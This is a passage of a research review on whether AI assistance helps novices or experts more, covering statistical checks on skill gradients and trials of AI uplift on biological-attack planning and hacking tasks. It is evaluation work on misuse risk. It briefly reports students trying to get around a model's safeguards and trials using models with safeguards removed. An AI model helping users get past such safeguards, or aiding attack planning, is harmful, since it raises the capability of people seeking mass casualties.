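Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, tried to measure skill in a subject separately from skill in using AI. They asked 179 Texas A&M University students, mostly undergraduate engineers, to spend three hours a day for three days teaching themselves how large language models work. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the other could use anything except language models, including textbooks, videos and other people.

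On the final exam, the ChatGPT group scored an average of 56% and the others 48%. Anand and Idan found that "AI interaction competence" predicted who gained more from ChatGPT. They use the term for the ability to write precise prompts, filter and check the answers, and refine them over several rounds. Students' grades and their scores on a test before the study did not predict who gained more. Students who knew little about the subject gained more from ChatGPT than students who knew a lot, but only if they were good at using it.

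Some beginners in the ChatGPT group also received an outline of the topics to study and their order. They scored 45%, compared with 38% for beginners without an outline, and the students who were worst at using AI gained the most from it. Neither difference met the usual standard for statistical significance. An extra hour of study a day made no difference.

There are several reasons to treat the separation of the two skills with caution. The course was about language models, so a student who used them well probably knew something about them already. Anand and Idan also describe their measure of ability with AI inconsistently. In one place they say that students rated their own ability before the study, and in another that they inferred it from the students' behaviour and never asked for a self-rating. Twenty students left the group without ChatGPT and nine left the group with it, which makes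 the groups harder to compare. The study found no clear difference by prior knowledge, but with so few students it could have missed one.

A larger trial had similar results. Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, randomly gave AI to some of 673 IT apprentices in the last year of their training at German vocational schools. AI raised performance by 26 to 31 percentage points on tasks beyond their curriculum. The gains tended to be largest on the tasks that apprentices did worst without AI, and were generally larger for apprentices who knew more about AI. A novice at a task can therefore still do well with AI, as long as they know how to use it.

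### The withdrawn paper on materials scientists

The most striking result in favour of top performers came from a paper that nobody should now rely on. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described a large American company that had given more than 1,000 of its scientists an AI tool for inventing materials. The paper reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. According to the paper, the best scientists nearly doubled their output and the bottom third gained very little, because the best could tell which of the AI's suggestions were promising while the others wasted time testing bad ones.

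Newspapers covered the paper widely, and Autor and his MIT colleague Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, praised it. In early 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials science raised doubts about it. MIT reviewed the paper and announced in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the source or reliability of the data, or in the truth of the research. It asked the website hosting the paper to withdraw it and said the author was no longer at the university.

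It is easy to use the paper by accident, because articles and reports written before May 2025 still cite it, and later ones can repeat its claim without checking. The result is also very plausible, since the explanation is nearly the same as the one for the Kenyan entrepreneurs. It would have been especially valuable for research on misuse, because the paper was supposed to be a large study of laboratory scientists in their real jobs. The best scientists may well gain most from AI in some laboratories, but this paper gives no reason to believe it, and any summary that depends on it needs another source.

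### Which tasks go with this pattern

The experiments in Kenya and at the debating competition are the two that directly show larger gains for stronger users. In both, the user had a lot to decide. The entrepreneurs in Kenya had to work out what was wrong with their business, what to ask about and which answers to act on, whereas a support agent starts with a customer's particular problem and participants in the writing experiment had a set assignment. Coding agents leave a similar part of the work to people. Anthropic estimates that in a typical session users make about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only about 20% of those about how to do it.

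The quality of the advice also seems to matter, if some users can tell good suggestions from bad ones. The Kenyan assistant gave the same user both useful and harmful ideas, so a business could do better or worse depending on which ones the user chose. But skilled workers don't always spot bad advice. On the business case where GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion, skilled consultants accepted its answer too, and AI made the whole group less accurate.

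The evidence about long tasks is weaker. Long tasks give users more chances to go wrong and make them wait longer to learn the result, and the Kenyan experiment ran for two months. But the debates took only three days, and METR's trial of real programming work included no beginners. Long tasks are also usually more open-ended, and no experiment has varied length while keeping the amount of choice the same.

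The first premise, that less-skilled people gain more from AI, therefore holds for many short tasks with a clear goal but fails in at least two settings where users had to decide for themselves what to do next. None of these studies included anyone trying to do something dangerous. A dangerous project could include both short questions that a chatbot can answer directly and long stretches in which the user has to decide what to do next.

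## Checking that a difference by skill is real

When an experiment finds that one skill group gains more from AI than another, the difference may come from how the researchers measured the gain, sorted people by skill or chose participants. These errors usually show up in the published numbers, so readers can often find them without the raw data.

### Absolute and relative gain

In an invented example, AI raises the chance of completing one step of a project from 30% to 50% for novices and from 80% to 90% for experts. Novices gain more in both absolute terms (20 percentage points compared with 10) and relative terms (1.7 times compared with 1.1 times).

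Now suppose the project has five such steps, all of which must succeed, and that the steps are independent. The chance of finishing is then the one-step chance raised to the fifth power. For novices without AI, that is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%.

| Steps | Novices | Novices' gain | Experts | Experts' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% → 50% | 20 points, 1.7 times | 80% → 90% | 10 points, 1.1 times |
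| 2 | 9% → 25% | 16 points, 2.8 times | 64% → 81% | 17 points, 1.3 times |
| 5 | 0.24% → 3.1% | 2.9 points, 13 times | 33% → 59% | 26 points, 1.8 times |

The relative gain favours novices more strongly with every added step. The absolute gain favours experts slightly at two steps and by a wide margin at five. If 1,000 novices and 1,000 experts each tried the five-step project, AI would add about 29 successes among the novices and 263 among the experts. Either group can accurately be said to have gained most, depending on whether the gain is relative or absolute.

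Which group gains more can depend on the measure, even for a single step. AI cuts the novices' failures from 70 in 100 to 50 (a 29% reduction) and the experts' from 20 to 10 (a 50% reduction), so the experts gain more if the researcher compares percentage reductions in failures. A reader therefore needs the underlying scores as well as the percentage gains.

Equal gains can also look like levelling. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out a simple model in which AI adds the same amount to every worker's output. A worker who goes from 4 to 6 gains 50%, and one who goes from 8 to 10 gains 25%. Relative inequality falls, although AI has helped both equally and the gap between them is still 4. Whether AI really works this way is an open question. It didn't in the writing experiment, where the stronger writers' grades did not rise at all.

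The customer support study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues passes this check, because its best agents showed no significant gain. If their true gain was close to zero, it was close to zero on any scale, so the choice of measure can't change which group gained more.

### When one step depends on another

The five-step calculation assumes the steps are independent, but they seldom are. A careful person tends to do well at every step, and someone who misunderstands the project may fail at all of them. People can also often retry a failed step. In the table below, the chances of success at each step are the same as before (30% and 50% for novices, 80% and 90% for experts), and only the connection between the steps changes.

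| Assumption | Novices finishing all five steps | Experts finishing all five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Steps are independent | 0.24% → 3.1% | 33% → 59% |
| Some people are good at every step, others bad at every step | 15% → 30% | 52% → 59% |
| Whoever passes one step passes them all | 30% → 50% | 80% → 90% |
| Steps are independent, but everyone gets three tries at each | 12% → 51% | 96% → 99.5% |

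The second row assumes that each group contains capable people, who pass each step 90% of the time, and struggling people, who pass 10% of the time. AI turns some of the struggling people into capable ones. To match the one-step chances, a quarter of the novices must be capable without AI and half with it. Novices then gain 15 points and experts 7, so novices again gain more on both measures.

Allowing three tries at each step favours novices even more, because the experts were nearly certain to finish anyway. But a second try helps only people who notice that the first one failed.

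A single weak step can also limit success on the whole project. If novices succeed at one step only 1% of the time with or without AI, they can't finish more than 1% of projects, however much AI helps with the other steps. Results for separate steps alone therefore don't show who gains more on a whole project. Researchers have to test the whole project, or at least learn how often the same people fail at more than one step and whether they can retry a failed step.

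### Ceilings

A test cannot fully measure how much AI helps experts if they get nearly full marks without it. Suppose novices score 4 out of 10 without AI and 8 with it, while experts score 9 and 10. However much AI helped the experts, their scores could not rise by more than one point. When this happens, the skilled group's scores bunch at the top. A test that is too hard does not measure any progress novices make if they score zero both with and without AI.

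Cruces and colleagues checked for this in their experiment with Argentine adults. They piloted the task to make it hard for less-educated people but still possible without AI. Without the assistant, both groups' scores were spread widely over the 10-point scale. With it, about 13% of less-educated participants and 21% of more-educated ones scored close to full marks.

The ceiling therefore affected more of the educated group, so their measured gain may be slightly too low. It is unlikely to explain the whole 0.41 standard deviation difference between the groups' gains. For that, the 21% near the top would have needed to score about two standard deviations higher than the scale allowed.

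### Luck in the skill score

A score on one task reflects both skill and luck. The lowest scorers include some people who are weak and some who misread a question or had a harsh grader. On the next task the luck tends to even out, so the group improves on average without any help. The top group includes people who were lucky, so it tends to fall back. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A study that ranks people by one score and then measures their improvement from that same score will find that low scorers gain more than high scorers, even if AI has no effect.

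The control group in Noy and Zhang's writing experiment shows how large this effect can be. Participants without ChatGPT who scored 2 points below average on their first piece, on a scale of 1 to 7, typically scored only about 0.8 points below average on their second. The grades were noisy, with a correlation of only 0.44 between two graders' marks for the same piece.

Participants with ChatGPT who started 2 points below the average typically ended about 0.3 points below it, closing 1.7 points of the gap. Only 0.5 of those points were due to ChatGPT, because that is how much more of the gap they closed than the control group did. A study without a control group would have attributed all 1.7 to ChatGPT. The difference by skill is still real, because the confidence interval around the 0.5 runs from about 0.3 to 0.8, entirely above zero.

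The comparison by skill in the consulting experiment lacks this correction, because Dell'Acqua and colleagues charted the improvement of the weaker and stronger halves only for consultants with AI. Consultants who scored a full point higher on the preliminary task scored, on average, only 0.17 points higher on the main one, so much of the weaker half's catching up could have happened without GPT-4. However, the 0.17 comes from consultants with and without AI together, so GPT-4 may itself have weakened the link between the two scores. The experiment also included 130 consultants who did both tasks without AI. Splitting them into halves in the same way, and subtracting each half's improvement from that of the matching half with AI, would show how much GPT-4 helped each half.

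A randomly chosen control group removes the error because luck evens out with or without AI. At Taobao, for example, Ni and colleagues sorted agents by earlier customer ratings, which depend partly on luck. The ratings of unlucky agents in the lowest fifth would have recovered without the assistant too, so comparing them with the control group cancels out the recovery. In a trial like this, noisy ratings make the true difference by skill look smaller, because they put some strong agents in the weak group and some weak agents in the strong group.

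Researchers can also sort people by a different measure from the one they use to track improvement. Brynjolfsson and colleagues averaged agents' ranks over three months, which evens out some of the luck, and separately sorted them by time in the job, which short-term luck doesn't affect. Both methods gave the same pattern. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends measuring both skill in the task and familiarity with AI before assigning people to groups.

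### Sample size

The average effect of AI is a difference between two groups. The skill gradient is a difference between two such differences, so chance affects it more. Suppose that N people take part, half of them with AI, and that their scores have a standard deviation of σ. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, is:

Average effect: √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

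Skill gradient, with equal numbers of novices and experts: √(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

If a study has equal numbers of less-skilled and more-skilled workers, the standard error of the difference in AI's effect between the two groups is twice that of the average effect. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample, detecting a difference as large as the average effect takes four times the sample needed to detect the average effect itself. If the difference is half as large, it takes 16 times the sample. The statistician Andrew Gelman made this argument in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018).

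The table applies his formulas to a case where AI raises scores by 0.4 standard deviations on average. The sample sizes give an 80% chance of detecting the gradient. Detecting the average effect with the same probability takes about 200 people.

| Novices' gain | Experts' gain | Gradient | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | about 200 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | about 800 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | about 3,100 |

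In the extreme case where experts gain nothing, the difference by skill is no harder to detect than the average effect. Gelman considers a difference half the size of the average effect a reasonable starting assumption, though he stresses in a 2023 follow-up that this depends on the subject. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends about four times the sample needed to detect the average effect, which is the right size if the difference is as large as the average effect.

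A study too small to detect a skill gradient reliably can also exaggerate the gradient when it does find one. A study with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has only a 10% chance of detecting a gradient half that size. The gradient estimates that reach significance are, on average, more than three times too large, because only overestimates are large enough to be significant.

Even the coding trials by Cui and colleagues, with 4,867 developers, were too small to check whether a difference by skill is real. The standard error of their average gain was 10.3 percentage points, so for a comparison of two equal halves of the sample it would be around 20. The trials would probably not have detected a difference even if junior developers had gained 30 points more than senior ones. Cruces and colleagues designed their experiment to measure the gap between education groups. With 1,174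 people, the standard error should be about 0.12 standard deviations, and the difference of 0.41 is more than three times that.

Trials on hazardous tasks tend to be much smaller. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had 153 participants. If half of them had been experts, it could have reliably detected a gradient only if it was at least about 0.9 standard deviations, more than twice the Argentine gradient.

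### Subgroups chosen afterwards

Researchers can split workers in many ways, such as by age, schooling, years in the job or earlier scores. If AI helped everyone equally and researchers tested 20 unrelated splits, there would be a 64% chance that at least one looked significant at the usual 5% level. The bloggers at Data Colada, who write about research methods, suspect that researchers often find interactions (effects that differ between groups) by trying splits until one gives a significant result. Possible signs of this include an odd cutoff, a split that nobody would have predicted, or a striking effect in a subgroup when the study found no average effect.

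The Kenyan experiment by Otis and colleagues fits that last description, but the researchers had planned in advance to compare stronger and weaker businesses, which rules out a search through many splits. The estimate is still imprecise. The confidence interval for the average effect (−0.06 to 0.16) implies a standard error of about 0.056. Doubling that gives a rough standard error for the gap between the two halves, and so an interval of 0.05 to 0.49 around the estimate of 0.27. The true gap could be almost nothing or nearly twice the estimate. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a 0.5% threshold for new claims about AI, stricter than the usual 5%, and by this rough calculation the gap doesn't meet it.

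Cruces and colleagues registered their cutoff, half of a degree, before the experiment, though it looks odd enough to be suspicious. They chose it because Argentina's public universities are free and open to anyone with a high school diploma, so many people enrol and complete very little. They also moved the cutoff and left out the people who had not finished a degree, and got similar results.

Another common mistake is to conclude that two groups differ because AI had a significant effect in one and not in the other. At Taobao, ratings rose significantly for the middle fifth of agents but not for the next fifth up. This doesn't show that the middle fifth gained more, since the two effects may be almost the same size but fall on either side of the significance threshold. Showing that would take a direct test of the difference. It is much safer to conclude that the lowest and highest fifths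 differ, because ratings rose significantly in one and fell significantly in the other.

### Samples cut off by hiring

Most workplace studies cover only the narrow range of skill that a firm hires, and a trend within that range may not continue outside it. Suppose AI helps people of average skill most, because complete beginners can't use its advice and top experts don't need it. A firm that employs only people of above-average skill would find that its weakest workers gained most. Extending that trend downwards would predict even larger gains for complete beginners, who would actually gain almost nothing.

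A narrow range of skill also makes it harder to detect how gains vary with skill. *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?*, a guide from a Cambridge brain research unit (the MRC CBU), points out that restricting the range of one variable reduces the chance of finding an interaction. If a firm's workers cover half the range of skill, the difference in gain between the weakest and strongest is about half as large, and detecting it takes a sample about four times as large.

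The consulting experiment is the clearest case of a study with a narrow range of skill, because Boston Consulting Group had already screened all the participants. They were all early in their careers and made up about 7% of the firm's consultants in non-managerial roles. At best, comparing the less skilled half with the more skilled half shows how AI affects differences among very able people. It gives no direct evidence about someone the firm would have rejected, let alone someone with no training in business.

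Even Cruces and colleagues, who recruited participants from outside firms, did not cover the full range of skill. Participants needed a personal computer, which excluded less-educated people somewhat more often, and 35% of those who qualified did not finish. Everyone had at least a high school diploma. The task required no specialist knowledge, so even the least-educated participants could attempt it without AI, whereas beginners often cannot attempt laboratory work without it.

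## Why gains depend on skill, and what that predicts for hazardous work

The skill differences in customer support, the writing experiment and the Argentine office task hold up under these checks. Whether they carry over to a laboratory or a computer network depends on what caused them, which is the second premise of the argument. Researchers have offered several explanations, which may all be partly true but predict different things about hazardous work.

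### Passing on the habits of top performers

Brynjolfsson and colleagues think their support assistant learned what the best agents did and passed it on to the others. Agents adopted 38% of its suggestions on average. Productivity rose by about 25% among the fifth of agents who initially followed the suggestions most closely, and by 10% among the fifth who initially followed them least. Once they had the assistant, weaker agents changed their wording more than stronger agents did, and the two groups' chats became more alike.

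This evidence is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it. As the economists acknowledge, the agents who followed the suggestions may have been the ones with the most to gain from them. Chats also become more alike when everyone copies from the same source, whether or not that source learned from the best agents.

If the explanation is right, an assistant can pass on only what its training examples contain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that these examples can include tacit knowledge, because an AI that learns from examples doesn't need anyone to write down the rules. But support chats are unusually complete examples, since nearly everything an agent does for a customer is in the text. A written account of laboratory work leaves out most of what the worker did by hand. The explanation therefore predicts larger gains for beginners where skilled work consists of words or code,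 and much smaller gains elsewhere.

### Letting the AI do the task

In Noy and Zhang's writing experiment, the grades converged even though nobody had trained ChatGPT on the best participants' work. Many people handed in what ChatGPT wrote. If everyone did that, they would all get the AI's score, and each person would gain the difference between that score and what they would have scored alone. Even if nobody learned anything, weaker writers would gain more, and a writer as good as the AI would gain nothing.

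The same explanation covers the consultants' business case, in which many people accepted GPT-4's wrong answer. It predicts that weaker users will gain most on any task the AI can complete alone, and that everyone who relies on the AI will do badly when the AI is wrong.

### Choosing and checking

Users also differ in what they ask and which answers they act on. The Kenyan entrepreneurs got similar advice, but the weaker ones tended to pick the generic suggestions. Anand and Idan saw hints of a related problem among their students. The students who started out knowing least improved most without ChatGPT, but with it the gains were more even and those students got no obvious extra benefit. Anand and Idan suggest that a beginner may not know what to ask a chatbot, or may not notice that an explanation is incomplete. But this part of their analysis is exploratory, and they also found that beginners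 who were good at using AI gained more than other students.

Noticing that the AI's advice is wrong is a skill of its own, called error detection. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, built a mathematical model of it. Suppose a person gives a task to an AI, checks the answer, and redoes the task by hand after spotting a mistake. Then:

chance of success = a + (1 − a) × e × p

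Here a is the chance that the AI is right, e is the chance that the person notices when it is wrong, and p is the chance that the person succeeds alone. In an invented example, a weaker user succeeds alone 50% of the time and notices none of the AI's mistakes, while a stronger user succeeds alone 75% of the time and notices 90% of them.

| How often the AI is right | Weaker user's gain | Stronger user's gain |
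|---|---|---|
| 30% | −20 points | +2 points |
| 50% | 0 | +9 points |
| 70% | +20 points | +15 points |
| 90% | +40 points | +22 points |

With an unreliable AI, the result resembles the Kenyan experiment, where the weaker half did worse and the stronger half did somewhat better. With a reliable AI, it resembles the writing experiment. The less skilled begin to gain more than the more skilled when the AI is right about 63% of the time. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) contains the related result that knowing where an AI is unreliable becomes less valuable as the AI becomes more reliable overall.

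The first row assumes that the weaker user keeps relying on an AI that is usually wrong. Huang and colleagues explain this reliance by noting that employers bear much of the loss from a worker's mistakes, so a worker may sensibly save effort by checking less. In the basic version of their model, access to AI never makes the outcome worse when the worker and the employer want the same thing. An attacker working alone bears the losses from his own mistakes, so their main explanation doesn't apply to him. Access to AI would leave him worse off only if he trusted it too much, as beginners might.

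The best evidence on real users comes from radiologists. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) analysed data on 227 radiologists who assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. On average, the AI cut their error rate only from 9.9% to 9.4%. Radiologists who were less accurate alone gained more, by 0.69 percentage points for each standard deviation of lower accuracy. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy also gained more, by 0.49 percentage points for each standard deviation of better matching. To keep luck from distorting the comparison, Martin measured each radiologist's skill on one set of patients and their gain on another.

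These are associations, and the one for confidence is not statistically significant under some other reasonable measures of it. But they suggest why studies that measure only skill disagree. More accurate radiologists also tended to have better-calibrated confidence, so they had less to gain from the AI but were better able to use it. When Martin left confidence out of the analysis, the association between skill and gain was half as large and no longer significant.

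Poor checking doesn't explain every loss. At Taobao, the best agents' ratings fell, but Ni and colleagues doubt that these agents trusted the assistant too much, because they followed its suggestions less often than others did and were more sceptical of them in a survey.

### Two economic models

Autor and Thompson's *Expertise* (2025) examines what remains of a job after a machine takes over part of it. In their model, a worker can do any task up to their level of expertise but none above it, and must be able to do every task that remains in the job. The hardest remaining task therefore determines who can do the job. Less-skilled people can do it if the machine takes over the hardest task, whereas automating the simple tasks raises the average level of the remaining work and fewer people qualify.

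Autor and Thompson's main example compares two kinds of clerk. Computers took over basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks in the United States and left them the problem-solving. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of these clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17 after inflation. Inventory clerks lost their more expert tasks and kept the counting and stocking. Their number rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. In a more familiar example, quoted by MIT Sloan, Thompson says satellite navigation made a taxi driver's knowledge of the streets unnecessary, which lowered wages and brought in many more drivers.

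For misuse, the number of people who can do the work matters more than their pay. An AI that removed the hardest step of an attack would let more people carry one out, much as satellite navigation let more people drive taxis. If it removed every other step but left the hardest, it would save time for people who were already capable and add few new attackers. The comparison is loose, because the data concern earlier computers rather than chatbots, and because a group of attackers can divide the steps between them.

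*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) distinguishes AI that only gives advice (a "co-pilot") from AI that also does the work itself (a "co-worker"). In the paper's model, less knowledgeable people handle routine problems and pass the ones they can't solve to more knowledgeable people. A co-pilot mostly helps the least knowledgeable, who can now solve harder problems without a human expert. People who know more than the AI have no use for its advice. A co-worker competes with the least knowledgeable for routine work, and gives the most knowledgeable a large, cheap workforce that needs them only for the hard problems. If the co-worker is also good enough at hard problems, both groups gain.

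Ide and Talamàs point out that the experiments showing larger gains for weaker workers tested AI that gives advice, so the results may not extend to AI that works by itself. However, "gain" in their model means higher wages, and an attacker doesn't compete with AI for a job. Even without that competition, the model suggests that advice is most useful to people who know least, and that an AI worker is most useful to people who can solve the problems it can't.

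### Five questions about a task

The explanations lead to five questions that researchers can ask about any task before they run an experiment:

1. Does the model know what the weaker user lacks? If it does, that user can gain a lot, while a skilled user already has the knowledge.
2. Can the user check the answer? If only skilled people can, they lose less to the AI's mistakes.
3. Does feedback come fast and cheaply? People who can't judge an answer may still be able to try it, see it fail and ask again.
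4. Does the task need practised hand skill? Advice alone can't supply it.
5. Can the model act by itself? The user then needs less skill to carry out the work, but still has to set the goal and deal with failures.

The table applies them to five kinds of work. "Gain" means the increase in the chance of completing the task, in percentage points. For the hazardous tasks, the table assumes the model doesn't refuse to help.

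| Task | Model knows what weaker users lack? | Can they check the answer? | Fast, cheap feedback? | Hand skill needed? | Can the model act by itself? | Who should gain more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No | Partly | Weaker workers |
| Coding | Mostly | Partly, by running the code | Yes for small programs, less so for large projects | No | Yes | Weaker users on small, well-defined tasks; people who know the subject on large projects |
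| Planning a biological attack | Much of the published science | Rarely | No | Not for the plan itself | Only the reading and writing | Novices on separate questions; experts on a whole plan |
| Laboratory work | The written part | Rarely | No | Yes | No | People with some practice |
| Cyberattack | Much of it | Partly, by seeing whether an attempt works | Often, but failures can alert the target | No | Increasingly | Novices on routine attacks; experts against well-defended targets |

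The answers are judgements, and those in the biological planning row are the most debatable. A novice could gain a lot on a written test, because they start with so little knowledge and a model may answer each question well. But a plan also depends on asking all the right questions and noticing when two answers conflict, and nothing corrects a mistake until somebody acts on the plan. The predictions about who gains most are therefore opposite for the test and the plan.

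In laboratory work, people with some practice should gain most from AI advice. Complete beginners lack the hand skill to use it, and experts can already carry out standard procedures. A trial that compared only beginners with experts might therefore miss the largest gain.

Cyberattack most resembles coding. The work is done on a computer, and the attacker can often see at once whether a program has run. But attackers can experiment less freely than programmers, because a failed attempt on a real network may lead its owners to strengthen their defences.

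### How much difference agents could make

If an AI agent could complete a whole task without mistakes, every user would get the same result, whatever their skill, and those who could have done least without it would gain most. Gains would then favour novices as strongly as possible.

Current evidence falls well short of that. In Anthropic's data on coding sessions, the small gap in success between people in software jobs and everyone else stayed the same between October 2025 and April 2026, although both groups' success rates rose. Sessions still went much worse when users seemed not to know the subject. So agents have made knowledge of coding less important, but not knowledge of the subject.

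On long tasks, a skilled user can improve the results of even a reliable agent. Suppose a task has 20 independent steps and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time. A user who never notices a mistake will finish 36% of the time. The stronger user from the earlier example, who catches 90% of mistakes and fixes three-quarters of those, will finish 72% of the time. If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, the figures are 82% and 94%. A fivefold drop in the agent's mistakes shrinks the gap between the two users from 36 percentage points to 12.

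Ide and Talamàs reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. In their main model, the most knowledgeable people always gain from autonomous AI, unless it knows as much as they do, in which case they lose. Experts' advantage would then shrink fastest in cyberattacks, where agents can do the whole job on a computer. It would shrink more slowly in planning a biological attack, because checking a plan takes knowledge that the agent may not have. Ide and Talamàs treat robots that do manual work as a separate technology, so we can learn little from their model about laboratory work. Agents that only read, write and run software would leave the manual work to the user.

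### Explanations chosen after the results

A sceptic could object that these five questions can explain any result. Their yes-or-no answers allow 32 combinations, far more than there are good experiments, and whoever chose the questions already knew the results. If the weaker entrepreneurs in Kenya had gained most, the first question would have explained that equally well, since the assistant knew things about business that they didn't. Otis and colleagues themselves changed their explanation between drafts.

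The objection holds for the first two rows of the table. They summarise known results, so their agreement with those results is no evidence for the explanations. The other three rows contain claims that could turn out to be false. The explanations would be in doubt if complete beginners gained as much from AI in the laboratory as people with some practice, if experts gained more than novices on separate biology questions, or if experts kept the same advantage in cyberattacks as agents improved.

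Several trials on hazardous tasks have already reported results, so even these rows are not true forecasts. Answers such as "partly" also make a failed prediction easy to excuse. A stronger test would change one feature of a task at a time. Researchers could give everyone the same AI on a harmless task and randomly give half of them a tool that flags wrong answers. If error detection explains the gradient, the tool should help weaker users most. Anand and Idan ran a similar test on knowing what to ask by giving some beginners an outline of topics, but the results were inconclusive.

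## Trials on hazardous tasks done at a computer

The five questions led to the prediction that in biology, novices would gain most from AI on separate questions, while experts would gain most on a whole plan. For hacking, the prediction was that novices would gain most on routine attacks and experts against well-defended targets. Few trials on hazardous tasks test both novices and experts with and without AI, so much of the evidence covers only one group.

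### Biology experts and students in one trial

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial of PhD-level and student-level participants, with and without AI. The 50 PhD-level participants had a doctorate in biology and professional laboratory experience, and the 50 student-level participants had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly gave half of each group GPT-4 and internet access, and the other half internet access only. Everyone did five written research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, in a supervised session of up to five hours. An expert who didn't know who had used AI scored the answers from 1 to 10, and a second expert checked the scores.

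| Measure (out of 10) | Experts' gain from GPT-4 | Students' gain from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

These results are some evidence against a levelling effect. The experts' accuracy rose more than three times as much as the students', which widened the gap between the groups by 0.63 points. On two of the five tasks, students with GPT-4 did about as well as experts without it, but experts with it did better still.

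The evidence is weak, though. None of the gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for making many comparisons, although the gain in accuracy would have been if OpenAI had tested only overall accuracy. The 0.63-point difference between the two groups' gains is even less certain. The formula for the skill gradient gives a standard error of 0.4 times the standard deviation of the scores with 100 people. The difference would therefore be significant only if that standard deviation were below about 0.8 points, which is very little spread on a 10-point scale.

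The experts also used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the ordinary version, which sometimes refused. About 10% of the students' conversations contained a refusal, compared with 1% of the experts', and students spent time trying to get around the safeguards. Part of the experts' larger gain may therefore come from the better model. About half the students used language models every day and very few of the experts did, which could have favored the students, but OpenAI found no effect of earlier use on accuracy. The students were also more educated than OpenAI had intended, so it draws no strong conclusions from comparing the two groups.

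It isn't clear which prediction this trial tests. The five tasks were separate and covered different processes, so students should have gained more than experts. But each task asked for a full step-by-step answer, and a participant who missed an early step got no points for the later ones in that part. In this respect the tasks were more like short plans, on which experts should gain more. Because either outcome could be made to fit the predictions, the result gives them little support.

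### Novices answering biology questions

The trial by Zhang and colleagues shows a much larger gain, but only for novices. It used models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, on eight sets of tasks. The ten participants without a scientific background answered written questions, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. The other 47 did long tasks that required programming, usually one each. The results on written questions therefore come from ten people who answered many questions.

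Overall, AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about 3.4 times as high. The headline figure is 4.16 times, but its confidence interval (2.63 to 6.87) is for an odds ratio, which compares the odds of being right instead of the share of right answers.

Experts with only the internet had answered four of the question sets given to the novices, and novices with AI beat them on three. On a test of practical virology, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while the experts scored 22.2%. On a test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% without AI and 41.3% with it, while the experts scored 31.0%. The experts did better on a test of molecular biology, scoring 32.5% to the 25.3% of novices with AI.

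Models working alone often did better than either group. On the molecular biology test they scored 49.2%, nearly twice as much as the novices using them. Many novices seem to have overruled correct answers or asked poor questions, and Zhang and colleagues found that those who deferred more to the models did better.

This fits the explanation that AI helps weaker people most when they let it do the task. On the pathogen test, the models alone averaged 41.1%. If everyone had handed in the models' answers, novices would have gained 31 points and experts 10. Experts who used their own knowledge to improve on those answers would have gained more than 10 points, but no expert had AI, so the test did not measure this.

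The novices were also bad at knowing when they were wrong. When they said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45% of the time with AI and 35% without it. A confident mistake affects only one question on a quiz, but it can ruin a whole plan.

One of the eight sets of tasks, a long virology design problem, was closer to a whole plan. Novices scored 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. That matches the prediction that novices gain less on whole plans. However, the researchers gave all participants, but not the models, the key scientific paper, which probably helped the control group most. Participants also missed part of the instructions by accident, and some models refused to help.

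### Novices writing attack plans

Other researchers have asked novices to write complete plans, at first in small trials. In 2024 RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The survey of earlier work in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64). The trial used models from summer 2023, and with only 15 teams it could have missed even a large effect.

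In 2025 Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had 8 to 10 people, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed marking scheme. Gupta and colleagues report that participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and those with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. The groups were too small to show precisely how much Claude helped, and the trial had no expert group for comparison.

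Gupta and colleagues ran a far larger trial at Amazon, with 527 participants in four weapons fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Every field except nuclear required at least one relevant university-level course, and nobody could have finished a degree in the subject. One group planned with only the internet, another planned with a model that Amazon had not yet released, and a third planned with only the internet on the first day and revised the plan with the model on the second. Experts then rated the plans without knowing which participants had used AI.

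The model's help counted as "material uplift" only if it improved one or more ratings by at least 10% of the scale. The improvement also had to be statistically significant, both for plans written from scratch and for revised ones.

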